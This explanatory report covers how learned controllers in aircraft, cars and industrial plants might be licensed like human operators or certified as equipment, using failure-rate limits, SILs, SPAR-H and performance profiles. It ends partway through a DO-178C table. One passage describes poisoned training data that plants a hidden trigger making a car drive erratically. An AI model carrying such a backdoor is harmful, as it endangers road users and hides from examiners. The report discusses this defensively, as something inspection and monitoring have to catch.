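# Verifying and Licensing Learned Controllers in Safety-Critical Systems

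## Learned controllers and the failure rates that safety rules demand

A control system keeps a machine or process working as people want, such as by holding an aircraft at its altitude, a car in its lane or a chemical reactor at its temperature. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the rule a controller uses to turn measurements into commands. In a learned controller, a computer has derived all or part of that rule from data or by trial and error. Learned controllers already steer cars, and companies are developing them for aircraft, medical devices and industrial plants.

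A wrong output in any of these places can kill someone, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether the system is safe enough to use. The usual methods for deciding this are poorly suited to learned controllers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, explains why in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Conventional techniques assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and nobody designed a learned rule in that sense.

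### The feedback loop and the learned part

Take an autopilot that holds a small aircraft at 3,000 metres. A barometer, the sensor, measures air pressure. The controller, a computer, converts the pressure to an altitude, compares it with 3,000 and computes a command. An electric motor, the actuator, moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that tips the nose up or down. The aircraft, which control engineers call the plant, then climbs or sinks, the pressure changes, and the barometer takes its next reading. If a gust lifts the aircraft by 20 metres, the loop brings it back down. A simple hand-written rule for this is

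u = K₁(3,000 − h) − K₂v

where u is the elevator command (positive for nose up), h the altitude in metres, v the rate of climb, and K₁ and K₂ two numbers that an engineer has chosen. Anyone with the training can read off what this controller will do at any altitude.

A learned version would replace the formula with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with perhaps thousands of fitted numbers, called parameters, where the formula had two. An engineer can give a reason for K₁, but as the FAA roadmap points out, nobody can trace the parameters of a large network back to the requirements they are supposed to meet. Each command in the loop also changes what the sensors measure next, so a run of small errors can carry the machine into conditions that its training never covered.

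The network may handle only part of the control loop. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) divides the loop into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and allows for conventional software, machine learning or a mixture of the two within it. In perception, a network might take a camera image and report a pedestrian. If it misses the pedestrian, the vehicle will not brake, even if its braking rule is sound. In decision, the learned component selects a course of action using a picture of the world that other components have supplied. ACAS X, the newest standard for aircraft collision avoidance, is an example. It uses risk models developed through machine learning, whereas its predecessor used logic that people had designed scenario by scenario. A decision can be dangerous even when the picture is perfect, so McDermid and colleagues analyse perception and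 decision errors separately. In direct control, the learned component turns sensor readings into actuator commands, and there may be no intermediate result for an engineer to inspect.

### Training, and when it stops

There are two main ways to fit the parameters. One is to train on examples. Engineers collect situations together with the right answers, such as many hours of data from skilled pilots holding altitude. A program then adjusts the parameters until the network's commands come close to the pilots', typically by minimizing the sum of the squared differences. The result depends on the examples, so McDermid and colleagues ask for evidence that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

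In reinforcement learning, the engineer writes a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, instead of supplying the right answers. For the autopilot, it might subtract points for every metre of altitude error and for every violent movement of the elevator. The program then tries out commands, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the parameters to raise the total score over a whole flight. The reward function therefore has to express much of the safety requirement. If the engineer forgets to penalise flying too slowly, the finished controller may fly too slowly. If the simulator models turbulence incorrectly, the controller will have trained in conditions that differ from real flight.

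Either kind of training can stop before the system enters service or continue during it. In a frozen system, which the FAA calls "learned AI", the developer fixes the parameters before use. A learning system, which the FAA calls "learning AI", keeps changing its parameters in service. The developer can still update a frozen system by collecting data from service, retraining, and issuing a new version, which must then go through safety assurance. Nobody can examine every version of a learning system, since there may be a new one each minute. The FAA treats the assurance of learning systems as a research topic.

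### The vocabulary of approval

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. If the specification allows an autopilot 30 metres of error in gusts up to a stated strength, engineers verify the autopilot by showing that its error stays within 30 metres in those gusts. Validation means checking that the specified system does what is needed in real use. An autopilot could pass verification but fail validation, because 30 metres of error may be too much for the traffic around it.

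Certification is official approval of a product or design. For example, an aircraft that already holds a standard airworthiness certificate must be certified again before it can carry AI. Licensing is official permission for a particular operator to perform a task, as with a driving licence, which covers only the person who holds it.

Every approval holds for an operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system may work. Standards for automated cars call this the operational design domain. For a driverless taxi, it might be certain streets in dry weather, below a set speed. Hazards depend on the domain. McDermid and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that needs different precautions in a retirement home than in a factory, even though it is physically the same robot.

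### How rarely equipment may fail

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the central guidance on how manufacturers can show that the systems of large aircraft are safe. It classifies failure conditions by their effects and sets a maximum probability for each class. A major condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may occur with a probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour at most. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition, which may seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and 10⁻⁹, or once in a billion hours, for a catastrophic condition, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 333 years to fly a billion hours, so no test programme can confirm the catastrophic limit directly.

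The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The authorities put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Analysing every hazard against one shared limit was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept these values because aircraft built to them have proved acceptably safe in service. It does not treat them as targets for the accident rate, and it does not accept a calculation alone when experience indicates that the failure can happen.

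The second condition, which may be harder for a learned controller to meet, is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure, apart from a few physically implausible cases. On a plain reading, this rules out a network whose wrong output could by itself bring down an airliner, even if someone could show that it errs once in a billion hours. The FAA wants developers to gain experience with AI on small drones and experimental aircraft, which it holds to a lower standard than scheduled passenger flights.

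Industrial plant has a comparable scale in IEC 61508, the general standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electrical and electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. A level belongs to a safety function, such as "close the valve when the pressure passes the limit", and, as the software firm itemis stresses in its glossary, never to the system as a whole. For functions that work continuously or respond to frequent demands, the levels set these ranges:

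| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Functions that act only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, have limits per demand instead of per hour. At SIL 4, the system must fail in fewer than one in 10,000 demands. The hourly scale stops at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour, the same figure as in aviation but for a different reason. The standard's draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), describes this limit as what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

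That draft also divides AI into three classes of software technology. It covers class I, and class II only together with the extra requirements of a companion specification. It excludes class III software, though SILs can still apply to the hardware that runs it. IEC closed voting on the new edition on 13 November 2026, and the 2010 edition remains current until the new one is published.

### Dividing the target

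All these limits apply to a whole failure condition or safety function. Engineers divide them among the parts, and the resulting limit for a learned part can be stricter or looser than the overall one.

When any one part's failure is enough to cause the harm, the parts' failure rates add up, so a learned part must fail less often than the limit for the whole chain allows. Suppose a function may fail dangerously at most 10⁻⁶ times an hour. The designer might allow 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the sensor, 10⁻⁷ for the computer and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the valve, for a total of 9 × 10⁻⁷.

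When the harm requires two parts to fail on the same flight, the probabilities multiply. In a worked example from the FAA, one part fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ an hour (once in 50,000 hours) and another at 10⁻⁶. On a flight of 2.5 hours the chance that both fail is

(2 × 10⁻⁵ × 2.5) × (10⁻⁶ × 2.5) = 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰

or 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour, comfortably inside the limit for a catastrophe. Neither part comes anywhere near 10⁻⁹ alone. This is the opening for a learned controller: pair it with something that catches its failures, and it can be thousands of times less reliable than the system.

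The reliability required of a component depends on what backs it up. In the same FAA example, the part that fails once in 50,000 hours is also paired with a component whose failure can stay hidden for several flights. This design does not comply, even though the combined probability is only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight. Once a hidden failure has removed the protection, the remaining part must fail no more than about 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour, and this one fails twice as often. A learned controller whose backup might have failed undetected would therefore have to fail no more than about once in 100,000 hours, regardless of the combined probability.

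Multiplication also assumes that the two failures are independent. A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several units or safeguards fail together, and the FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. Its list of possible common causes includes design errors and the failure of a sensor that feeds several systems. Two copies of one network that share a camera would presumably count as one part, since any image that causes an error in one copy causes the same error in the other.

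Industrial plants can use a wider range of safeguards to meet the required failure rate. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, starts from the plant's risk with its ordinary control system and divides the necessary reduction among electronic safety systems, other technology and external measures. Suppose a learned controller would let a reactor over-pressurise once in ten years, and the tolerable rate is once in 100,000 years. The safeguards must reduce the risk 10,000-fold, and a relief valve and an independent shutdown system could each supply a factor of 100. A reactor can usually shut down, but Rausand notes that some equipment is safe only while it is being controlled. An aircraft in flight is an obvious example, so its backup must be able to fly it.

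A more basic problem is that the multiplication needs a failure rate to start from. Hardware wears out more or less at random, so its failure rate can be estimated from records of past units. A frozen network does not wear out, and it gives the same output for the same input, right or wrong. Rausand calls such failures systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause and persists until someone changes the design or the way of working. The IEC draft states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", and it allows developers to claim the target once they have met all the standard's requirements. A frozen controller's failure rate in service depends on how often the inputs it handles badly occur in its operating domain, and therefore on roads and weather as much as on the network.

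### The question and five answers

Pilots do not have to meet such failure rates. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to flight crew errors. If the crew can recognise a warning and respond without being overloaded, the safety analysis assumes that they will respond. Confidence in pilots comes instead from an authority examining them, licensing them and reviewing their record.

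A learned controller does work that a pilot or driver used to do. Like them, it acquired its skill through practice, and nobody can determine that skill by inspecting its parts. It is also a product that a company makes in identical copies and is responsible for. The question is whether an authority can approve it like a human operator, by examination and record of performance, or whether engineers must verify it like equipment, and what each approach requires before deployment. For aircraft, the FAA has chosen the second approach: "Treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human." Its reason is that calling AI a copilot blurs who is responsible. The wider debate is still open and has five main positions.

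Advocates of licensing would test the controller on its tasks, measure its success and failure rates by task and condition (its performance profile), and let it work where it does at least as well as a qualified person. Advocates of learning assurance would certify how the controller was developed, using planned and documented evidence that the data, the training and the resulting model are fit for the intended function. Advocates of formal verification want a mathematical proof that a model of the system has a stated property for every input or starting state in a given set. Advocates of run-time assurance would add a verified monitor and a backup controller, which override the learned controller before the system leaves a safe set of states. Advocates of safety cases would have the developer present a structured argument, supported by any kind of evidence, that the system is acceptably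 safe for a stated use. For automated cars, they take a competent and careful human driver as the minimum standard.

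## The case for licensing a learned system as a human operator is licensed

Advocates of licensing want authorities to approve learned controllers much as they already approve pilots and reactor operators. The procedures for licensing these people are more elaborate than a driving test, and much of the argument depends on which parts of them also apply to a machine.

### How an authority approves a person

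Nobody may work the controls of a US reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), except trainees under supervision. *Operators' Licenses* (1987, amended many times since), Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the conditions. A trainee first completes the employer's course. It must include at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away), made at the plant or on a simulator that copies its control room. A physician must then certify that the trainee's health will not cause dangerous errors.

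The written examination samples 14 topics, from the physics of fission to emergency procedures. It has 75 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 80%, according to the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*. The practical test consists of a plant walk-through and a simulator session, and it covers normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. Applicants must also show that they can work as part of a control-room team. They may reapply two months after a first failure, six months after a second, and two years after each later one.

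An operator's license covers one plant and only the controls it specifies, expires after six years, and cannot be transferred. To keep it active, the operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under a licensed colleague's direction before working alone again. Every operator takes a practical test each year, a comprehensive written examination in each training cycle of at most two years, and a medical examination every two years. Operators also rehearse events they may never face in their careers, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power every year, and a stuck control rod every two years.

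Two less conspicuous provisions in the Code of Federal Regulations matter for machines. One requires the plant's owner to keep testing the simulator against the real plant for as long as the simulator is in use. When trainees use it to earn their required experience, its physics must also match the reactor's most recent fuel load. The other provision forbids applicants and employers from doing anything that compromises an examination, intentionally or not.

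Airline pilots go through a similar process. In the United States an applicant for the airline transport pilot certificate normally needs 1,500 hours of flying and must pass a written test and a flight test. Captains need a medical every year, or every six months from the age of 40. An airline may roster pilots on a type of aircraft only if they have made three take-offs and landings in that type within the past 90 days. Under the standard rules a captain must take a proficiency check at least once a year, with another check or a simulator course in between.

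### Individual records and error probabilities

All this produces a file on each person. A reactor operator's file contains the examination papers, the operator's answers, the examiners' evaluations and records of any extra training in weak areas. When renewing a licence, the NRC also looks at reprimands and notices of violation. Many airlines grade each pilot on competencies such as manual flying, communication and workload management, often on a scale from 1 to 5. A training captain can see from such a file that a pilot is weak on crosswind landings and needs another session, but nobody could use it to calculate the probability that the pilot will mishandle the next one.

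Safety analysts need that kind of probability to calculate the risk of a whole plant. They have to estimate, for example, the chance that the crew fails to close a certain valve in time, without knowing who will be on shift. They use a human error probability, which is the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task under given conditions. The discipline that produces these estimates is human reliability analysis.

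SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, uses a worksheet to estimate the probability of human error. The analyst first classifies the task as an action or a diagnosis. An action, such as pressing a button or turning a dial, has a base error rate of 0.001. A diagnosis, which means working out what is wrong, has a base rate of 0.01. The analyst then rates eight performance-shaping factors, the circumstances that make an error more or less likely: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the layout of controls and displays, fitness for duty, and how the organisation runs its work. Each rating has a multiplier that adjusts the base rate.

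Suppose an operator has to close a valve with barely adequate time (a multiplier of 10) and under high stress (a multiplier of 2), while everything else is normal. Then

0.001 × 10 × 2 = 0.02

or one failure in 50 attempts. With several adverse factors, simple multiplication can give probabilities of 1 or more, so when three or more are present SPAR-H uses a correction,

P = bM / (b(M − 1) + 1)

where b is the base rate and M the product of the multipliers. Take a diagnosis with barely adequate time (10), high stress (2) and high complexity (5). Simple multiplication gives 0.01 × 100 = 1, certain failure, while the corrected figure is about 0.50.

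Such numbers may not be reliable. Most of the SPAR-H multipliers come from an older method whose handbook was published in 1983. The NRC has written that practitioners lack consistency, and that the many available methods rest on different assumptions and often give different results. Researchers have compared the predictions with the behaviour of licensed crews in full-scale simulators, most extensively in an international study based at Halden in Norway. The predictions varied widely between methods and between teams of analysts. The smallest probabilities are also hard to check in simulators. At a failure probability of 0.001, twenty crews would each have to attempt the same action 50 times to produce one failure on average.

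The licensing proposal would require a learned system to be "at least as good as a qualified person", which is meaningless without a failure rate for that person. A rate estimated from a worksheet could easily be several times too high or too low. A fair comparison requires qualified people to do the same task in the same simulator as the learned system, with an examiner counting failures the same way for both.

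### Why license a machine at all

The simplest argument for licensing a learned system is that examiners already license human pilots, even though they cannot trace a landing back through a pilot's brain to a written requirement. If a neural network's opacity disqualified it, the same standard would disqualify human pilots.

Li, Zhang and Kaloudi observe in *Could We Issue Driving Licenses to Autonomous Vehicles?* that taxi passengers trust a driver's licence as a sign of enough training, a sound mind and good enough health, without asking how the driver reaches decisions. They also point out that existing safety standards mostly address whether a vehicle's hardware and software work as intended, while a separate system of schools, tests and licences qualifies the driver. In a fully automated car the driver is software within the vehicle, so neither system examines its driving ability.

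A second argument for licensing is that exhaustive testing is impossible. Describing a drone's situation with only 20 variables, such as wind speed, visibility and the distance to the nearest tree, and allowing each only ten values gives 10²⁰ situations. A simulator that ran a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years to test them all. Authorities can't test pilots exhaustively either, so they developed licensing, in which they test a sample of situations and grant permission for similar work.

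Examiners can also test a machine more thoroughly, in some respects, than they have ever tested a pilot. Because it doesn't tire, they can run it through ten thousand landings in a night. They can fail an engine at every second of the climb, and rerun a landing with only the wind changed. Tests can also check whether a machine meets the human standard, at least for single tasks. Measuring a human error probability of 0.02 takes a few hundred or a few thousand runs, whereas no test programme could verify the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

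The two numbers behind that last advantage measure different things, so comparing them requires care. A crew can miss one valve in 50 without a disaster because other people and safety systems can catch the mistake. The crew's error rate is a fair benchmark for a controller that replaces the crew only if those safeguards stay in place.

A harder objection is that a licensing test leaves most of a person's abilities unexamined, and works because examiners already know a great deal about people. Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, noted that no US state tests whether drivers can recognise visual patterns, presumably because everyone can. They worried that a computer might fail to recognise hazards such as a downed power line or a flooded road. Their point about the test still holds, although part of their evidence,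 that websites used picture puzzles to keep computers out, is out of date because software now solves those puzzles. Li and colleagues add that a driver who finds the car taking longer than usual to stop will realise that the road is slippery and slow down. Examiners do not check for this because they regard it as human nature.

A licensing test for a machine has to cover abilities that driving examiners have never had to write down, and nobody has a complete list of them. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this a central objection to driving tests for machines. The FAA rejects the comparison between machines and people altogether.

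Li and colleagues would respond with a broader check-up, including evidence that the training data cover everything a driving school teaches, even situations that learners know only in theory, such as giving way to an ambulance. Their "mental health" check looks for malicious code. An attacker who tampers with the training data could produce a car that drives normally except in one particular scenario, where it drives erratically. An examiner who did not know the trigger would pass that car, so this check has to include inspecting the software or monitoring it in service. The "physical health" check covers sensors and actuators, and how the car copes when one of them fails. The proposal now involves more scrutiny than that of the taxi passenger who asks no questions, and Li and colleagues themselves conclude that black-box tests must be combined with methods for understanding the network.

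### What evidence-based licensure demands

The most detailed licensing scheme comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) wrote it for the Air Force Research Laboratory in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*. They modelled it on the driving licence, which permits certain vehicles on certain roads for certain purposes but does not certify that the holder is safe beyond all doubt. A military authority would likewise license a system for stated missions and environments, under a stated way of operating. The licensee would often be a team of people and machines.

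For each property that matters, the developer writes what Tate and colleagues call a dependability case, which consists of a claim ("the system will not crash into obstacles"), the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. Besides test results, the evidence may include mathematical proofs about the design, earlier approvals of related claims, the system's history in similar conditions, and perhaps the developer's track record. The authority grants the licence when the cases together give enough confidence for the purpose at hand.

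Tate and colleagues list six things that such a scheme needs over the life of a system:

- an explicit statement of the safety and effectiveness requirements
- formal methods, meaning mathematical analysis of the software, during development
- normative models of how the system ought to behave
- a virtual test bed that can exercise single modules or the whole system
- run-time monitoring
- periodic recertification of systems that learn

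The normative models are the least familiar item. Human examiners can recognise bad flying, but a test of a hundred thousand simulated flights needs an automatic examiner. Tate and colleagues call this a normative oracle and describe it as an answer key, a grader and a score. One oracle might check whether the airspeed stays within 3% of its target, while another might check only whether a ground robot got stuck. Grading is often easier than controlling the vehicle, because a stuck robot is easy to recognise even though a good path across rough terrain may be hard to choose.

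Developers can also build an oracle into the finished product as a monitor, but Tate and colleagues cite the Boeing 787 as a warning. Its transponder software checked for misaligned data packets and had a routine to recover from them. Nobody had set a standard for the recovery routine or monitored it during testing, so the developers did not know how often packets arrived misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

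The authority widens a licence in steps. Suppose a reconnaissance drone plans its own flight paths. High winds push it off its path and spoil its estimates of its speed, which is dangerous near trees and utility poles. The authority might first license it for light winds over flat ground. The next licence would add stronger winds or obstructed ground, but not both together, and general permission would come last. The drone can enter service as soon as the permitted conditions are broad enough to be useful, and the data from service then support the case for a wider licence. If the drone learns in service, the authority has to test it again at intervals, or when a monitor shows its decisions drifting from the standard. The new licence may be narrower than the old one, in which case the operator may be able to restore the drone's original software.

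In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues acknowledge the weak points of this approach. They argue in the chapter on formal methods that testing alone cannot give enough confidence for life-critical decisions, and that mathematical analysis has to supply the rest. They concede that such analysis is very slow and often intractable even for small autonomous systems. Where it fails, they recommend a run-time monitor that switches to a safer alternative, but note that someone must verify the monitor as well. In the main volume, they acknowledge that the safety literature had little to offer on combining licences for modules into a licence for a whole system, and they judge the state of the art in 2016 insufficient for fielding systems that learn.

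The framework matters to the choice between examining a controller and verifying it because it calls for more than an examination and a good record. It has the name and form of a licence, with limited permissions, a record and periodic rechecks, but it also calls for proofs, monitors and structured arguments, which are the main tools of three of the rival positions.

### Provisional licences and driving tests

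Tate and colleagues model the step-by-step licence on the rules for teenage drivers. They describe Maryland's rules, under which new drivers may not carry passengers under 18 from outside the family for the first 151 days unless a qualified adult supervises. New drivers also may not drive alone between midnight and 5 a.m., except for work, school activities and similar purposes. The provisional period lasts 18 months and starts again after an accident or a traffic offence.

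Sivak and Schoettle, of the University of Michigan, think the precedent fails in one important respect. Graduated licences work for teenagers because practice in easy conditions prepares them for hard ones. As steering becomes automatic, they have more attention to spare for coping with darkness or a passenger. A self-driving car doesn't have this shortage of attention, even on its first mile. In their view, the car either has the hardware and software for a situation or it does not, so driving by day won't improve its performance at night if it lacks a sensor it needs in the dark.

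They still see a use for a restricted licence when a manufacturer chooses to limit its cars. A company might be confident in its car except in darkness and snow. The car would take a test for the remaining conditions and receive a provisional licence that excluded those two. After an upgrade, it would take the unrestricted test.

Sivak and Schoettle disagree with Tate and colleagues less than it seems. They deny that easy driving improves the driver, while Tate and colleagues mainly want easy driving as evidence and as a way to get some use out of a system whose limits they know. For a frozen system, Sivak and Schoettle seem plainly right, so a good record in daylight should count for very little when the company applies for a night licence. That record might show that the brakes and the planning software are sound, but the night test still has to cover everything that depends on seeing.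 A retrained version would be a new driver and would need its own licence.

Sivak and Schoettle also raise a problem that human examiners seldom face. People often break minor traffic rules, and a car that never does can be a hazard, for example when it joins a motorway at the speed limit while other traffic is much faster. By 2015 developers were already programming cars to cut corners and edge into junctions. An examiner would have to decide whether a car should pass for obeying the law or for breaking it sensibly, and write the decision down, because an automatic grader has no discretion.

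Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity test centre, has called for a national driving test for automated vehicles in the United States. Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*, reported some of the skills it would cover: turning left at a junction without a green arrow, halting at a stop sign, and noticing and yielding to a small pedestrian. At the time, the federal government had only voluntary guidelines for such vehicles, which did not include a driving test. Liu argued that a company ready for large-scale deployment should pass easily, so the test would delay only the weak ones. He accepted that no test could prevent every crash.

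The full Mcity proposal has two parts. The driver licensing test checks that the vehicle has basic competence in each of a fixed set of ordinary manoeuvres. The driving intelligence test estimates how often the vehicle would crash over long stretches of realistic traffic, using accelerated simulation to concentrate the rare dangerous encounters into far fewer miles. This division resembles the two human records, the examiner's file and the error probability. People take only the first kind of test, because no learner could drive long enough for an examiner to estimate a crash rate. A car that passes every manoeuvre can still have an unacceptable crash rate, so the licensing decision has to depend mainly on the second test.

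### Building a performance profile

Companies often cite a high total of miles driven with few crashes as evidence. Sivak and Schoettle asked how many of Google's first 1.2 million miles were driven at night and how many on motorways. They noted that all the publicly disclosed miles came from in and around two cities that Google had mapped in detail. In the same year, another self-driving car crossed the United States with a human driving only 34 of its 3,400 miles, or 1%. The useful information would be what happened during those 34 miles. A performance profile broken down by task and condition provides this kind of detail.

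Someone first has to choose the conditions. Human reliability analysis already has a list of them, called performance-shaping factors. In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) work out what these factors would mean for an automated car. They consider a fleet of driverless vehicles with remote human operators, and want to describe people and software in the same terms.

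| Factor in a human operator | Counterpart in an automated car |
|---|---|
| Attention | How the computer divides its resources among tasks |
| Fatigue, impairment, physical ability | Worn or badly calibrated sensors; limits on energy, memory and processing |
| Experience and training | Range of data and conditions in development, test results, extent of the approved operating domain |
| Bias | Skewed training data, weaknesses of the algorithm, limits of the sensors |
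| Risk tolerance | Safety margins, and the confidence level at which the car falls back to a safe stop |

Some factors transfer poorly. Correa-Jullian and colleagues find no direct counterpart to stress and suggest that safety margins capture what is left of it. An examiner can use the list to decide what to vary, such as a dirty lens, an overloaded processor or a junction unlike those in the training data. Turning the list into something like a SPAR-H worksheet would require a measured multiplier for every entry. Even then, multiplying them might give a misleading result. In an example from Tate and colleagues, a drone could manage wind and obstacles separately, but the combination could still be deadly, so they would license it for each separately before allowing both together. An examiner who suspects such an interaction has to test the combination.

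Suppose examiners are profiling a learned controller that lands a small cargo drone, and they count any touchdown outside the marked strip as a failure. In 10,000 landings in clear weather, they count 2 failures, a rate of 0.02%. In 500 landings in a strong crosswind, they count 5, a rate of 1%. The combined rate is 7 failures in 10,500 landings, or about 0.07%.

The 0.07% describes a place where fewer than one landing in 20 meets a crosswind, because that was the mix in the test. To predict the rate in service, the examiners multiply the failure rate in each condition by the share of landings that will take place in it, and add the results:

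P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where the p's are the failure rates and the w's the shares. If the drone will serve a coastal airfield where 20% of landings have a crosswind,

P = 0.8 × 0.02% + 0.2 × 1% ≈ 0.22%

This is more than three times the average from the test, although nothing about the controller has changed.

Now suppose that licensed drone pilots fly the same simulator and fail 0.05% of landings in clear weather and 0.5% in a crosswind. These two figures are invented, but they show why the breakdown matters:

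| | Clear weather | Crosswind | Average over the test mix | Service with 20% crosswind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 0.02% | 1% | 0.07% | 0.22% |
| Pilots | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.14% |

The controller and the pilots have the same average test result, but at the coastal airfield the controller would fail about 50% more often than the pilots. A licensing authority that had only the average might approve the controller for everything. With the profile as well, the authority could license the controller for clear weather, where it looks better than the pilots, and leave crosswind landings to people.

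Even that licence would be slightly premature. With only two failures, the 95% confidence interval for the clear-weather rate runs from about 0.002% to 0.07%, which includes the pilots' 0.05%. If the examiners extended the test to 30,000 landings and counted 6 failures, the upper limit would drop to about 0.04% and the controller's advantage would be fairly secure. The crosswind interval is wider in absolute terms, from about 0.3% to 2.3%. That uncertainty alone means the failure rate at the coastal airfield could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.5%. More crosswind landings would narrow this forecast far more than the same number in clear weather.

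The examiners also have to decide how finely to divide the conditions. "Crosswind" covers everything from a steady breeze to violent gusts, and a controller might land perfectly in a steady breeze but fail one time in ten in violent gusts. Ten conditions at three levels each give 59,049 combinations. Testing each combination 10,000 times would take about 590 million simulated landings, so the examiners have to omit or merge some combinations and justify each choice.

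Finally, the two provisions about reactor examinations apply here with more force. If the simulator models gusts wrongly, all the crosswind figures are wrong, and more runs only make them look more precise. Tate and colleagues therefore want the test bed itself tested. The examiners also need fresh scenarios every time, because a developer who has trained the controller on the examiners' own scenarios has in effect shown the candidate the exam paper. With people this takes dishonesty or carelessness, but with a learned controller it can happen through ordinary diligence, if engineers fix each failure the examiners report and then submit the new version to the same runs.

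### One driver in a thousand cars

A human licence is personal because the holder cannot transfer the skill behind it, whereas a frozen network's skill can be copied completely. If a company installs the same network in a thousand cars, Correa-Jullian and colleagues expect no variation within the fleet except what the company's hardware and software policies introduce. For an examiner's purposes, all thousand cars have the same driver, so the licensee is the software version.

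A human error probability is an average over many people, some careful and some careless, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. Copies of a network differ only in the conditions they meet, so their failure rate in a crosswind applies both to each copy and to the whole population. The individual and population records, which are separate for humans, therefore largely merge into one that is far more informative than a person's. A thousand cars driving for a year give the network a thousand years of experience, and a mistake in one car can lead to a correction in all of them.

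The drawback is that the cars also share every weakness, which exposes the whole fleet to common-cause failure. Suppose 1% of human drivers have a certain blind spot, such as misjudging the speed of a motorcycle at dusk. Among a thousand drivers, about ten will have it. If a newly trained network has a 1% chance of the same blind spot and runs in a thousand cars, the expected number of affected cars is also ten, but there is a 99% chance that none are affected and a 1% chance that all of them are.

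A licence is also harder to suspend when many cars run the same software. If the NRC suspends one operator, the plant will find someone else for the shift, but suspending a software version stops every car that runs it at once and may leave a city without its taxis. Regulators would be under heavy pressure to wait for more evidence, even though each day of delay exposes the public to the same fault in every one of those cars.

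Cars that run the same network still differ in their hardware. One may have a scratched lens and another a worn brake, so the network's licence would have to come with an inspection of each vehicle, much as a pilot's licence comes with a medical. If each car's network keeps learning, the cars also gradually come to drive differently, and the profile that the examiners measured at the start no longer describes any of them exactly. An authority would then have to recheck every car separately, as it does with people, or require the company to merge what the cars have learned into one new version and examine that.

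## The case for certifying it as equipment, through the way it was developed

Advocates of certification think comparing a learned controller to a pilot misleads people about how it fails. Pilots have to understand the modes and malfunctions of their automation, and the FAA warns in its 2024 roadmap that human-sounding language leads them to expect it to fail as a person would. A captain knows how a tired copilot goes wrong and can talk the problem over. A network might read runway signs correctly for months, then misread one because the low sun casts a shadow across it, without any hesitation that the captain could notice. The risk of such false expectations is one reason the FAA treats AI as an algorithm.

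The other reason is that when automation takes over a task, responsibility for it moves from the pilot to the designer, and aviation regulation relies on designers accepting that responsibility. The threat of losing a licence can make a pilot or a company more careful, but not a network, so the FAA makes the company that built the network show that the system is safe.

Once the network counts as equipment, existing regulations apply to it. They require equipment to perform its intended function and designers to keep the effects of failures acceptable, whatever technology the equipment uses. The FAA applied these rules to software when aircraft first used it, and expects them to work for frozen networks too. No accepted method yet exists for showing that a network complies.

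The FAA planned to draft a policy statement and a memo of technical considerations by the end of 2024, followed by position papers on particular uses in early 2026. It appears not to have issued a general policy since. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026), dated 30 March, puts AI in a category with "No standards or guidance in place yet" and requires developers to contact the policy division before using it. On 28 September, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no documents. For now, developers negotiate project by project through issue papers, in which the FAA and an applicant agree on how a novel design will show compliance.

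### How DO-178C assures ordinary software

Aircraft software normally gains approval through DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American standards body RTCA. It consists mainly of objectives, the results a developer has to demonstrate. How many apply depends on the software's design assurance level (DAL), which reflects the worst failure condition the software could cause.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
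|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, showing that it can change a decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No set amount |

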